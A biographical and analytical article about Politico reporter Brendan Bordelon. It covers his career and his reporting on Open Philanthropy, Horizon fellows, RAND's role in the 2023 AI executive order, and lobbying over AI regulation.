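# Brendan Bordelon, technology policy and lobbying reporter at Politico

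## Who is Brendan Bordelon, and what led to the technology beat?

Brendan Bordelon is an American journalist in Washington who covers the technology industry's influence on politics and policy for Politico, a news organization read mainly by people who work in or around government. He joined in January 2022 to write Morning Tech, Politico's daily newsletter on technology policy, and moved to the influence beat in 2023.

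People who follow AI policy mostly know Brendan Bordelon for a series of reports that began in October 2023. He traced the donors who pay for AI safety staff, research and lobbying in Washington, above all the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The series drew enough attention among AI safety researchers that a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum many of them use, compiled an index to it, the *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles*. The contributor wondered when in 2024 Bordelon might return to the technology sector in general, which he had by then covered for about seven years at three publications.

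### From political reporting to technology policy

Bordelon earned a bachelor's degree from the University of California, Riverside, in 2012. His early jobs were in general political news, at The Daily Caller, a conservative news and opinion site, and then at National Review, a conservative magazine. Neither job is evidence of his own politics.

Neither of Bordelon's titles in his second job, at National Review, involved technology. The job is usually summarized as two years as a political reporter, but in early 2015 National Review (2015) listed him as an editorial associate of its website and Joel Gehrke as the political reporter. By May 2016 Bordelon had the reporter's title, and National Review (2016) placed him under Alexis Levinson, a senior political reporter.

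Bordelon switched to the technology beat within the next seven months at Morning Consult, a company best known for opinion polls that also ran a newsroom at the time. He covered technology and cybersecurity policy in Congress. No public source gives his reason for the switch. The editors who hired him for his next job mentioned that he grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Silicon Valley, but they didn't connect this to his beat.

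One example of Bordelon's work on the new beat is a December 2016 article about net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers must carry all internet traffic on equal terms, without blocking or slowing particular sites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had made the principle a rule in 2015 by classing broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers telephone companies. Donald Trump had just won the presidency, Republicans were about to take control of the commission, and many of them had promised to scrap the rule. Benton's *Welcome to the Dawn Of A New Unified Republican Government* (2016), a daily digest of communications news, carried a summary of the article under Bordelon's byline.

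Bordelon, citing two officials inside the FCC, argued that repealing the net neutrality rule would be slower and harder than Republicans made it sound. The officials said the commission would have to issue a proposed rule, which usually takes months to draft, and then take public comments for about two more months. Ajit Pai, the Republican commissioner likely to run the agency at first, would also be expected to show some deference to whomever Trump nominated as permanent chairman. Benton's *Net Neutrality Rollback Under Trump Will Face Hurdles* relates that a federal appeals court had upheld the rule that June, relying on evidence of how the broadband market had changed over ten years. Republicans would struggle to argue in court so soon afterwards that the facts supported repeal.

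Trump settled the question of protocol within days of taking office by making Pai the chairman. The timetable estimate was sound, since the commission did not vote for repeal until December 2017. The courts were less of an obstacle than the officials expected, as the federal appeals court in Washington let most of the repeal stand in 2019.

National Journal, a subscription publication for people who work on policy in Washington, hired Bordelon as technology correspondent three months after that article. Its editors, Steven G. Smith and Ben Pershing, called technology "a very important beat" in their announcement, which Roush (2017) published in *National Journal hires Bordelon as tech reporter*. Bordelon started on March 27, 2017, and stayed for almost five years, longer than in any other job before Politico.

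Bordelon was writing about AI at National Journal well before ChatGPT made it a national subject. *As Congress pushes ‘piecemeal’ AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (July 2020) covered the first part of a national AI strategy by two House members, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat. They had worked on it with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank. National Journal was the first publication to see the paper, which dealt with AI's effect on jobs. Three more were to follow, on national security, ethics, and research and development.

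The paper made 25 recommendations, most of them addressed to a particular committee or agency. One was to let students spend Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income undergraduates, on AI-related job training. Another would have created training accounts in which employers and the government matched workers' savings. Bordelon covered these plans alongside bills already moving through Congress, including one from Senator Cory Gardner to put $1.25 billion over five years into AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bordelon described fear of China's investment in AI as the driving force behind all of these efforts.

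Bordelon was doubtful about the prospects of the Hurd–Kelly AI strategy. He opened the article with Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who welcomed the urgency in Congress and called the effort "very much piecemeal still". Bordelon wrote that Washington already had plenty of AI commissions and white papers, and that this plan could easily get lost among them. Hurd was also about to retire, which would leave the plan without its best-known advocate in the committees that had to act on it. But Bordelon noted that hardly any rival strategy had sitting members of Congress behind it. That December, the House passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing the strategy's principles. Binding legislation came that winter with the National AI Initiative Act, which passed as part of the annual defense bill.

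Two articles are a small sample, but in both Bordelon took a promise that politicians were making about technology and asked whether the machinery of government could deliver it, using sources close to that machinery. The method would be familiar to a political reporter, but the subject had changed, and so had the technical and legal knowledge the work required.

One of the experts Bordelon quoted in the 2020 article was Tim Hwang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thought Congress was better at adding money for AI than at deciding what the money should achieve. The center had opened the year before with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Bordelon did not mention the funder and had little reason to in an article about pending bills, but three years later he was reporting on that kind of funding.

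While at National Journal, Bordelon also earned a master's degree in international science and technology policy from George Washington University. He had already covered the field for several years, and the degree is his only formal qualification in it. *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor "Morning Tech" newsletter* (Ahmed, 2022) mentions the degree and gives his start date as January 25, 2022, when he was to begin writing the newsletter and covering "key policy debates around emerging tech". A year later Steve Heuser, Politico's global technology editor, announced Bordelon's move to the influence beat in a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. Heuser described Bordelon's National Journal work as covering "the interplay of tech policy, politics and power".

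### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

The 2023 reports were written for readers who already knew something about a movement and a grantmaker that most people in Washington had barely heard of until shortly before. The movement, effective altruism (EA), uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its first concern was global poverty, where a donor can compare charities by how much it costs them to save a life. Other parts of the movement work on farmed animal welfare, pandemic prevention and catastrophic risks from AI.

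People who began by funding malaria nets came to fund AI policy because of how many lives they could expect to save. Suppose a $1 million grant lowers the chance of AI killing everyone alive by 0.01 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected gain is 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001, or 800,000 lives. The same sum spent on nets, at roughly $5,000 per life saved, saves about 200. The figure for the AI grant is far larger if you also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

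The weak point is the 0.0001. Nobody can measure it, and the answer depends on it entirely. If it were ten thousand times smaller, the AI grant would save 80 lives in expectation, fewer than the nets. Supporters reply that a guess is still better than treating the risk as zero. Critics, including some within EA, answer that a method that lets a guess outweigh measured results can justify almost anything.

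Effective altruism (EA) has no membership roll, and people who share its ideas often avoid the label. Open Philanthropy is easier to define, because it has a staff and publishes its grants. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. The couple have supplied most of the money. The LessWrong catalogue calls Open Philanthropy the main financial backer of both AI safety and effective altruism. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but Bordelon's reports and most of the argument about them use the older name. Open Philanthropy's staff fund projects they think are worthwhile, and the people on those projects may not all be effective altruists or agree with the funder about AI.

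### Existential risk and near-term harms

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In the scenario researchers discuss most, developers build systems more capable than people, fail to give them the intended goals, and then cannot correct or stop them. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The idea had reached congressional hearings by the time Bordelon's first report appeared that October.

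Near-term harms are those that AI systems already in use can cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Police use of facial recognition is a long-standing example. The 2016 Benton digest that summarized Bordelon's net neutrality article also carried a commentary by Sandra Fulton of the advocacy group Free Press on a Georgetown law school study. The study found that the police systems affected more than 117 million people and that the technology was racially biased.

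A person can worry about both existential risk and near-term harms, and some measures, such as independent testing, would help with both. But the two concerns tend to lead to different laws. People who put existential risk first have favored rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, including a requirement to get a government license before developing advanced AI. Those who put near-term harms first usually want privacy law, or checks for discrimination in the systems that employers, landlords and police already use. Congress passes few technology laws, so it can matter a good deal which concern its staff hear about first, and from whom.

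### How an outside group can pay a government fellow

Some of those staff are fellows whose salaries come from outside the government. The practice is legal and long predates the argument over AI. It persists partly because Congress has few technical experts of its own, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

TechCongress, a nonprofit, is a typical case. Travis Moore founded it after working for a House member for six years and finding hardly anyone to ask about complicated technology questions. Roll Call reports that it has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, and that Moore modeled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's program for bringing medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. TechCongress' *Upskilling Government with Tech Talent* lists members of both parties who have had fellows, including Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Elizabeth Warren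 and Republicans John Thune and Tom Cotton. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows figure in Bordelon's 2023 reports, similarly pays technology specialists to spend time in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a state or local government, a university or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The person can stay on the home employer's payroll, and the agency may repay all, part or none of the salary. During the assignment, the main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply as they would to any official, so a fellow may not work on a matter in which the home employer has a financial stake.

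The same act covers bodies such as the Library of Congress but not the offices of individual members, although people often cite it for fellows in Congress. Those offices accept outside-paid fellows under the ethics rules of each chamber. In the House, a fellowship must mainly serve the fellow's education, and the office may not assign work that benefits the sponsor. The restrictions for both agencies and Congress concern the fellow and the organization that pays the salary, and have much less bearing on a donor who funds that organization.

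## What does Bordelon cover at Politico?

Bordelon spent his first year at Politico writing Morning Tech. Much of the newsletter tracked nominations, hearings and draft bills for professionals who follow them. The Benton Institute's *Brendan Bordelon*, a page of summaries of his articles, includes several from 2022 on the FCC. In one, he reported that Senate votes on President Biden's nominees to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had been delayed again because several Democrats were absent, one of them with COVID-19. In another, he wrote that Biden had not yet chosen an FCC inspector general. Bordelon thought the vacancy mattered more than usual because the inspector general audits the commission's spending, and the agency was receiving billions of dollars in pandemic relief and infrastructure money.

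Some of the newsletter already covered the industry's influence. The Benton Institute summarizes an early 2022 item in which Politico searched Facebook's ad archive and found that four groups representing the big technology companies had spent roughly $2 million since January on ads against antitrust bills. The trade group NetChoice accounted for most of the spending. In another item, Bordelon relayed a colleague's finding that at least 17 members of Congress had children who worked, or had recently worked, for Google, Amazon, Meta or Apple.

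In the memo announcing Bordelon's change of beat, which Talking Biz News published in early 2023, Steve Heuser singled out two other stories. The first was about the CHIPS and Science Act, signed by Biden in August 2022, which provided about $52 billion to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States. While Washington celebrated, Bordelon wrote that the effort would fizzle without immigration reform, and that Congress was unlikely to pass any soon. Chip companies need engineers with advanced degrees, but many of the people who earn those degrees at American universities are foreign, and the law caps how many can get permanent residence each year. The House had passed an exemption from the caps for some of them, but it was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

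Bordelon was right about Congress, which passed no such reform in the rest of Biden's term. But "fizzle", Heuser's word for the argument, looks too strong. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory in 2023, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and brought in technicians from Taiwan, but the factory was producing advanced chips by early 2025.

The second story, published in the fall of 2022, around the time Elon Musk bought Twitter, explained how little Musk had to fear from Congress. Heuser called it "perhaps the most incisive story published anywhere" on the question, though such praise is common in promotion announcements. Later events supported the story's conclusion. Republicans took over the House in January 2023, and within two months the Judiciary Committee was attacking the FTC for investigating Twitter. Two years after that, Musk was running a cost-cutting program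 for the Trump administration.

### The tech influence beat

In the memo, Heuser named Bordelon Tech Influence reporter and assigned him to lead coverage of the industry's "wide and deep influence on American politics and policy". Heuser also wanted stories about politicians' influence on the industry and expected Bordelon to work with colleagues in Europe. The move had to wait until Politico found someone else to write the newsletter.

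Emily Birnbaum covered technology lobbying for Politico from April 2021 until mid-2022, and Bordelon took up the subject after a gap of some months. Heuser did not mention philanthropy in describing the beat. The reports on Open Philanthropy fit it because the money came from a Facebook co-founder, though how well they fit depends on whether such a donor counts as part of the industry.

A copy of Politico's staff page from about 2024, *Brendan Bordelon*, lists him as a "tech lobbying and influence reporter" who tracks "how Silicon Valley burrows into Washington policy making", with particular attention to AI, advanced microchips and quantum computing.

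Bordelon also covered ordinary legislative news. In September 2023 he reported that John Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a "light-touch" AI bill. Two other senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had just proposed licensing, so the article showed that a senior Republican was backing a much milder approach. The bill Thune and Klobuchar introduced that November would have had companies test and certify their own riskiest systems against federal standards. It got through committee in 2024 and went no further.

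During the 2024 campaign, Bordelon's coverage of federal agencies extended to electoral politics. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, had angered technology investors with an aggressive antitrust program. Bordelon found that Democratic candidates in Arizona, Texas and Illinois were eager to be associated with Khan, while Kamala Harris, the party's presidential nominee, declined to appear with Khan or defend the agency's record. Silicon Valley donors were calling for Khan's removal, and some Democrats worried that Harris's silence would lose votes.

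In an article that August focused more on company strategy, Bordelon covered a letter in which Mark Zuckerberg told House Republicans that the Biden administration had pressured Meta over COVID-19 posts and that the company should have resisted more firmly. Bordelon wrote that the letter looked like a surrender only "on the surface", and the headline called it Zuckerberg's "new Washington game". Meta dropped its American fact-checking program five months later, just before Trump returned to office, which suggests that the letter was part of a longer effort to improve relations with Republicans.

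### Company money for AI fellows in Congress

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (December 3, 2023) is Bordelon's fullest account of company money in AI policy. Published seven weeks after his first report on Open Philanthropy, it describes a new group of six AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed fellows in government for 50 years, ran the program. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the funding, equivalent to about two of the six fellowships. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest.

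The offices were good placements for anyone interested in AI legislation. Two of the fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, two of the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI. Both senators already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. The other four fellows worked for the Banking Committee and Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Five of the six had PhDs, and two had worked for big technology companies.

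The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. Mundie told Bordelon about a dinner in July 2023 with Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS. The society takes one class of fellows a year, and Mundie pointed out that the next would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate in Congress. Parikh agreed to a special group, and AAAS had it running within about two months. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to ask for money, and gave a small amount personally. Mundie insisted that none of this was on behalf of Microsoft or OpenAI. OpenAI said the same, and Microsoft declined to comment.

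AAAS told Bordelon that the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows went. But the arrangement was unusual for the society. Its main program, which had more than 270 fellows that year, gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies contributed to that program in 2023, and Google and OpenAI had never given AAAS a grant before. Another $150,000 came from the Horizon Institute, through which Open Philanthropy funded its own congressional fellows.

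Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest and said most people would object if Bank of America or Chase paid for Banking Committee staff. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the companies had long used their money to gain an advantage. Bordelon found a more visible case in the House, where the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center policy group, thought that was probably legal but almost certainly unethical.

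Defenders of the fellowships say Congress would otherwise have even less expertise and would get it from worse sources. Travis Moore of TechCongress recalled that as a House aide he had to take his questions about a cybersecurity bill to a big technology company. He argued that fellows who understand the technology make it easier for an office to resist lobbyists. TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but had taken no corporate funding for two years. A Wyden aide called fellowships essential but said the senator would rather have the budget to hire permanent experts.

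Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, said fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them, a problem that cleaner funding wouldn't fix. According to Moore's figures, two-thirds of TechCongress fellows want to stay in Congress, but just under a third manage to.

Bordelon established who paid for the AAAS fellows and how the program came about, relying largely on people involved who spoke on the record. He gave no example of a fellow changing a bill in a company's favor, and the headline makes the companies' share sound larger than it was. There was still a conflict of interest, because the companies had a stake in the laws the fellows' offices were writing.

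### The 2024 campaign against strict AI rules

In May 2024 Bordelon reported that a newer group of lobbyists was winning the argument over AI in Washington. IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI startups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would give China America's lead in AI. The article focused on industry spending, which critics of his Open Philanthropy reports said he had neglected.

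Bordelon's main evidence that the campaign was working came from members of Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out and called for regulation. By 2024 Lieu was co-chairing the House's AI task force, and he told Bordelon that being scared of the most advanced models wasn't enough to legislate on: "I would need to know what is the threat". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said that colleagues had become more realistic about AI and that its dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who worked with Schumer on AI, said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned more about the models.

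Bordelon wrote that the campaign had caused key lawmakers to soften their language. The quotations show that they had softened it, or in Obernolte's case that he opposed licensing, but the cause is harder to establish. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and was better placed than most members to reach that view on his own. Lieu objected that nobody had specified the threat, which is a weakness in the safety advocates' case as much as a success for IBM. The lobbying and the doubts probably reinforced each other. Bordelon's account does make clear that by the spring of 2024 the people in charge of AI policy in the House did not want licensing.

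### The Trump administration and Anthropic in 2026

Two years later a Republican White House reopened the question, and Bordelon covered it with several colleagues. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet advanced AI models for national security risks before release if the developer agrees. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy would weaken the country's technological lead, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The final version explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

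Bordelon and colleagues reported that advocates of tougher rules were delighted anyway. The next morning's Playbook, Politico's main politics newsletter, quoted their article as describing "a sea change in Washington's willingness to tighten oversight" and saying that the advocates expected the order to lead to mandatory vetting and federal approval of advanced systems (Blanchard and Burns, 2026, *establishment dems surge maga quakes*). That was a lot to infer from a voluntary program, and the advocates wanted that outcome.

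Ten days after the signing, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Critics told Axios that this amounted to licensing under another name. In *Trump administration's laissez-faire AI policy unravels as new restrictions target Anthropic*, Bordelon, Miller and Haslett compared the move with the company's earlier fight with the Defense Department, which had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of their sources, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that officials now seemed most interested in "taking down Anthropic" and that the order had failed to stop them from forcing a disfavored company to pull its models late on a Friday. His complaint also appears in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*.

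So the advocates got a mandatory restriction much sooner than they could have expected, but it targeted one company and came from export law, not a general system of review. By July 1 the administration had lifted the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). "Unravels" fairly described policy in mid-June, though the change was less permanent than the word suggests.

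The June 2026 articles are the latest confirmation that Bordelon writes for Politico. The latest source for his exact post is a journalist directory's August 2025 entry, *Brendan Bordelon*, which lists him as a Politico reporter covering technology lobbying and influence.

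## What did the reports on AI safety funding find?

Bordelon published his five main reports on AI safety funding between October 2023 and March 2024. He wrote first about congressional fellows, then about a think tank's part in writing an executive order, and finally about groups that had started to lobby Congress openly.

### Horizon fellows in Congress

In *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (October 13, 2023), Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He described the fellows as part of a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks.

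Lazzaro recounted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) that the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and to the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce.

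Much of the evidence was already public. Horizon named its fellows and their host offices on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Bordelon combined this information and interviewed people about what he found.

Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and given almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes how it works. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, and then talk to possible host offices. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far less than an AI company would pay.

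Horizon became independent after that first class and spent $2.66 million in its first year on its own. It had other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna remained major donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

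Bordelon also reported that Open Philanthropy made two grants in 2023, of $5.5 million and $10 million, to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its research for the federal government. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the $5.5 million, and he used it for a technology policy training program and a research fund. The $10 million grant was apparently for biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy now lists it at $14 million.

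One piece of evidence was a leaked email about a licensing proposal, written by Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist. It connects RAND with the licensing idea, but it is not evidence that a Horizon fellow contributed to Blumenthal's plan.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told reporters that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules, and called that a conflict of interest. Horizon's fellows did not work for AI companies, so the objection applies to them only if money from a donor with a stake in an AI company reached a fellow, and that fellow influenced a bill that helped the company.

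Moskovitz, the donor, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking and recommended the $5.5 million gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

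The connection with OpenAI was weaker. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as the Daily Caller News Foundation pointed out in an article on Bordelon's findings. But OpenAI was purely a nonprofit then, and Open Philanthropy received a board seat but no shares for the grant.

Nobody disputes that the fellows received the money and worked in offices drafting AI legislation. The evidence that they influenced that legislation is much weaker, and includes no clear example of a fellow changing a bill. Bordelon reported that fellows were involved in negotiations over AI rules, but that would be expected of anyone handling AI for a senator.

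Blumenthal's licensing plan looks like the best candidate for a policy influenced by a fellow, but the timing is evidence against that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for licensing in May 2023, at a hearing Blumenthal chaired. Horizon's 2023 fellows started work that summer. If Blumenthal's fellow was one of them, the senator had heard the idea from Altman before the fellow arrived.

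The Washington Examiner later found somewhat closer connections. According to a Horizon profile, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls", a policy that many effective altruists favor because it limits China's access to advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

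Critics and supporters disagree about whether licensing would help AI companies. Critics say a license is a fixed cost that big companies can afford and small ones can't. If compliance cost $5 million a year, OpenAI would have spent less than 0.4 percent of its revenue on it in October 2023, when its annualized revenue was $1.3 billion, but the same bill could put a startup out of business. Supporters answer that licensing would apply first to the few companies building the most powerful models, including Anthropic, and that a startup with a modest model wouldn't need a license. The effect would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold.

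The critics of Open Philanthropy in Bordelon's reporting also feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". This is plausible, but it is an inference, and Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before the fellows came.

Bordelon found a conflict of interest by the ordinary standard, which doesn't require proof that anyone acted on it. Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, was paying for staff in offices that were writing AI rules. Bordelon did not show that the money changed the rules, or that Moskovitz gave it in order to help Anthropic.

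### How Open Philanthropy, Horizon and Moskovitz answered

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that Horizon was a separate organization. Its founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. Levine said Open Philanthropy had no active part in choosing the fellows, training them or finding them host offices.

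Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, gave a fuller defense to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that November. He said that he had run the project independently from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions and turned down donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. One fellow had helped run a federal program that gave out free COVID-19 tests and masks. Asked about fellows from big AI companies, Zwetsloot said some former employees were quite critical of the companies because of what they had seen there.

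Some evidence supports this. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Both men were responding to an accusation of control, and nothing in the October report contradicts them. But a donor doesn't need to give orders if the people it supports already share its concerns. Although Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, the program grew out of Open Philanthropy and so was probably best known, at least at first, among people who already followed effective altruism.

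In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. He can no longer profit from the shares personally, though his charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Personal profit was never a very convincing motive, since he had a fortune of more than $10 billion and had pledged to give most of it away.

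The same newspaper applied the conflict-of-interest argument to the Biden White House, using documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who worked there from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

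Buchanan's financial link to Open Philanthropy is weaker than it looks, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, so taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his work. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

### RAND and the 2023 AI executive order

Bordelon had much better evidence of influence in *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* (December 2023), which reported that RAND had helped draft the 2023 AI executive order. At an internal meeting that October, days before President Biden signed the order, Matheny had told colleagues that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

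According to Bordelon's article, Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz repeated those findings in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. That overlap is further evidence of RAND's influence, but RAND had also argued for the measures in public six weeks before Biden signed them.

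Section 4 contained the order's main rules for advanced AI. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had used about a fifth of that for GPT-4, and no model publicly known at the time had reached the threshold. The company had to describe the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The rule was much milder than licensing because the company did not need permission to go ahead.

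RAND did not deny taking part. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described the work as ordinary for a think tank, which does research and then shares it with policymakers. An AI researcher whom Bordelon did not name disagreed, calling RAND an "influence operation" because it had proposed key provisions itself instead of helping the administration draft "its own priorities". The conservative site Liberty Nation quoted the researcher's argument at length.

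The disagreement is about whether officials or RAND first had the idea for the reporting rules, and drafts alone can't show which. Officials who already wanted the rules may have asked RAND for text, and RAND may also have persuaded officials to want them. Both could easily have happened, since Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House and knew the people involved.

There is therefore good evidence that RAND worked on the order, but not that Open Philanthropy influenced that work. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates another gift of $10.5 million to October 2023. This brought the year's AI-related total to $16 million, and Matheny could again decide how to spend the money. RAND's annual revenue was more than $300 million, so the gifts were useful but not enough to make it dependent on the donor. They mattered more to its work on AI, where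 they paid for new staff and research.

Matheny was also one of the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and whose members hold no shares. He stepped down in December 2023, the month of Bordelon's report, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, though Cruz still described him as a trustee in the September 2024 letter. The reporting rules lasted until January 2025, when Trump revoked the order.

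### The culture clash

At the end of December, Bordelon published a long article on the people behind the funding, focusing on the culture clash between effective altruists new to Washington and the people who already worked on technology policy there. It included replies from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

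The article relied more on interviews than on records, so its evidence is harder to weigh. Some established policy people found the newcomers strange, which helps explain why the funding aroused suspicion even though outside money for congressional fellows was nothing new. Their reaction is not evidence of whether AI is dangerous or whether a grant changed a law.

### The first registered lobbyists

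After reporting on fellowships and think tanks, Bordelon covered open lobbying in *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp Up Lobbying* (February 23, 2024). The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each put almost $100,000 into lobbying that fourth quarter.

Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had organized the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that May. The Center for AI Policy was a new Washington group that wanted licensing. Some of its money came from a grant program of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had led the Anthropic funding round in which Moskovitz invested.

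This report was the easiest to verify. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and to disclose each quarter what they spend and which subjects they lobby on. These two groups had declared that they were trying to influence legislation, so nobody had to infer it.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, or about $17 million a quarter. The two AI safety groups' combined spending was a little over 1 percent of that quarterly figure. The companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the gap on AI alone was narrower, but they would still have outspent the groups after any reasonable adjustment. The report's main news was the groups' change in method.

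### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In March 2024 Bordelon reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million in 2021. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, organized the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It spent $180,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, about 0.03% of the gift's stated value.

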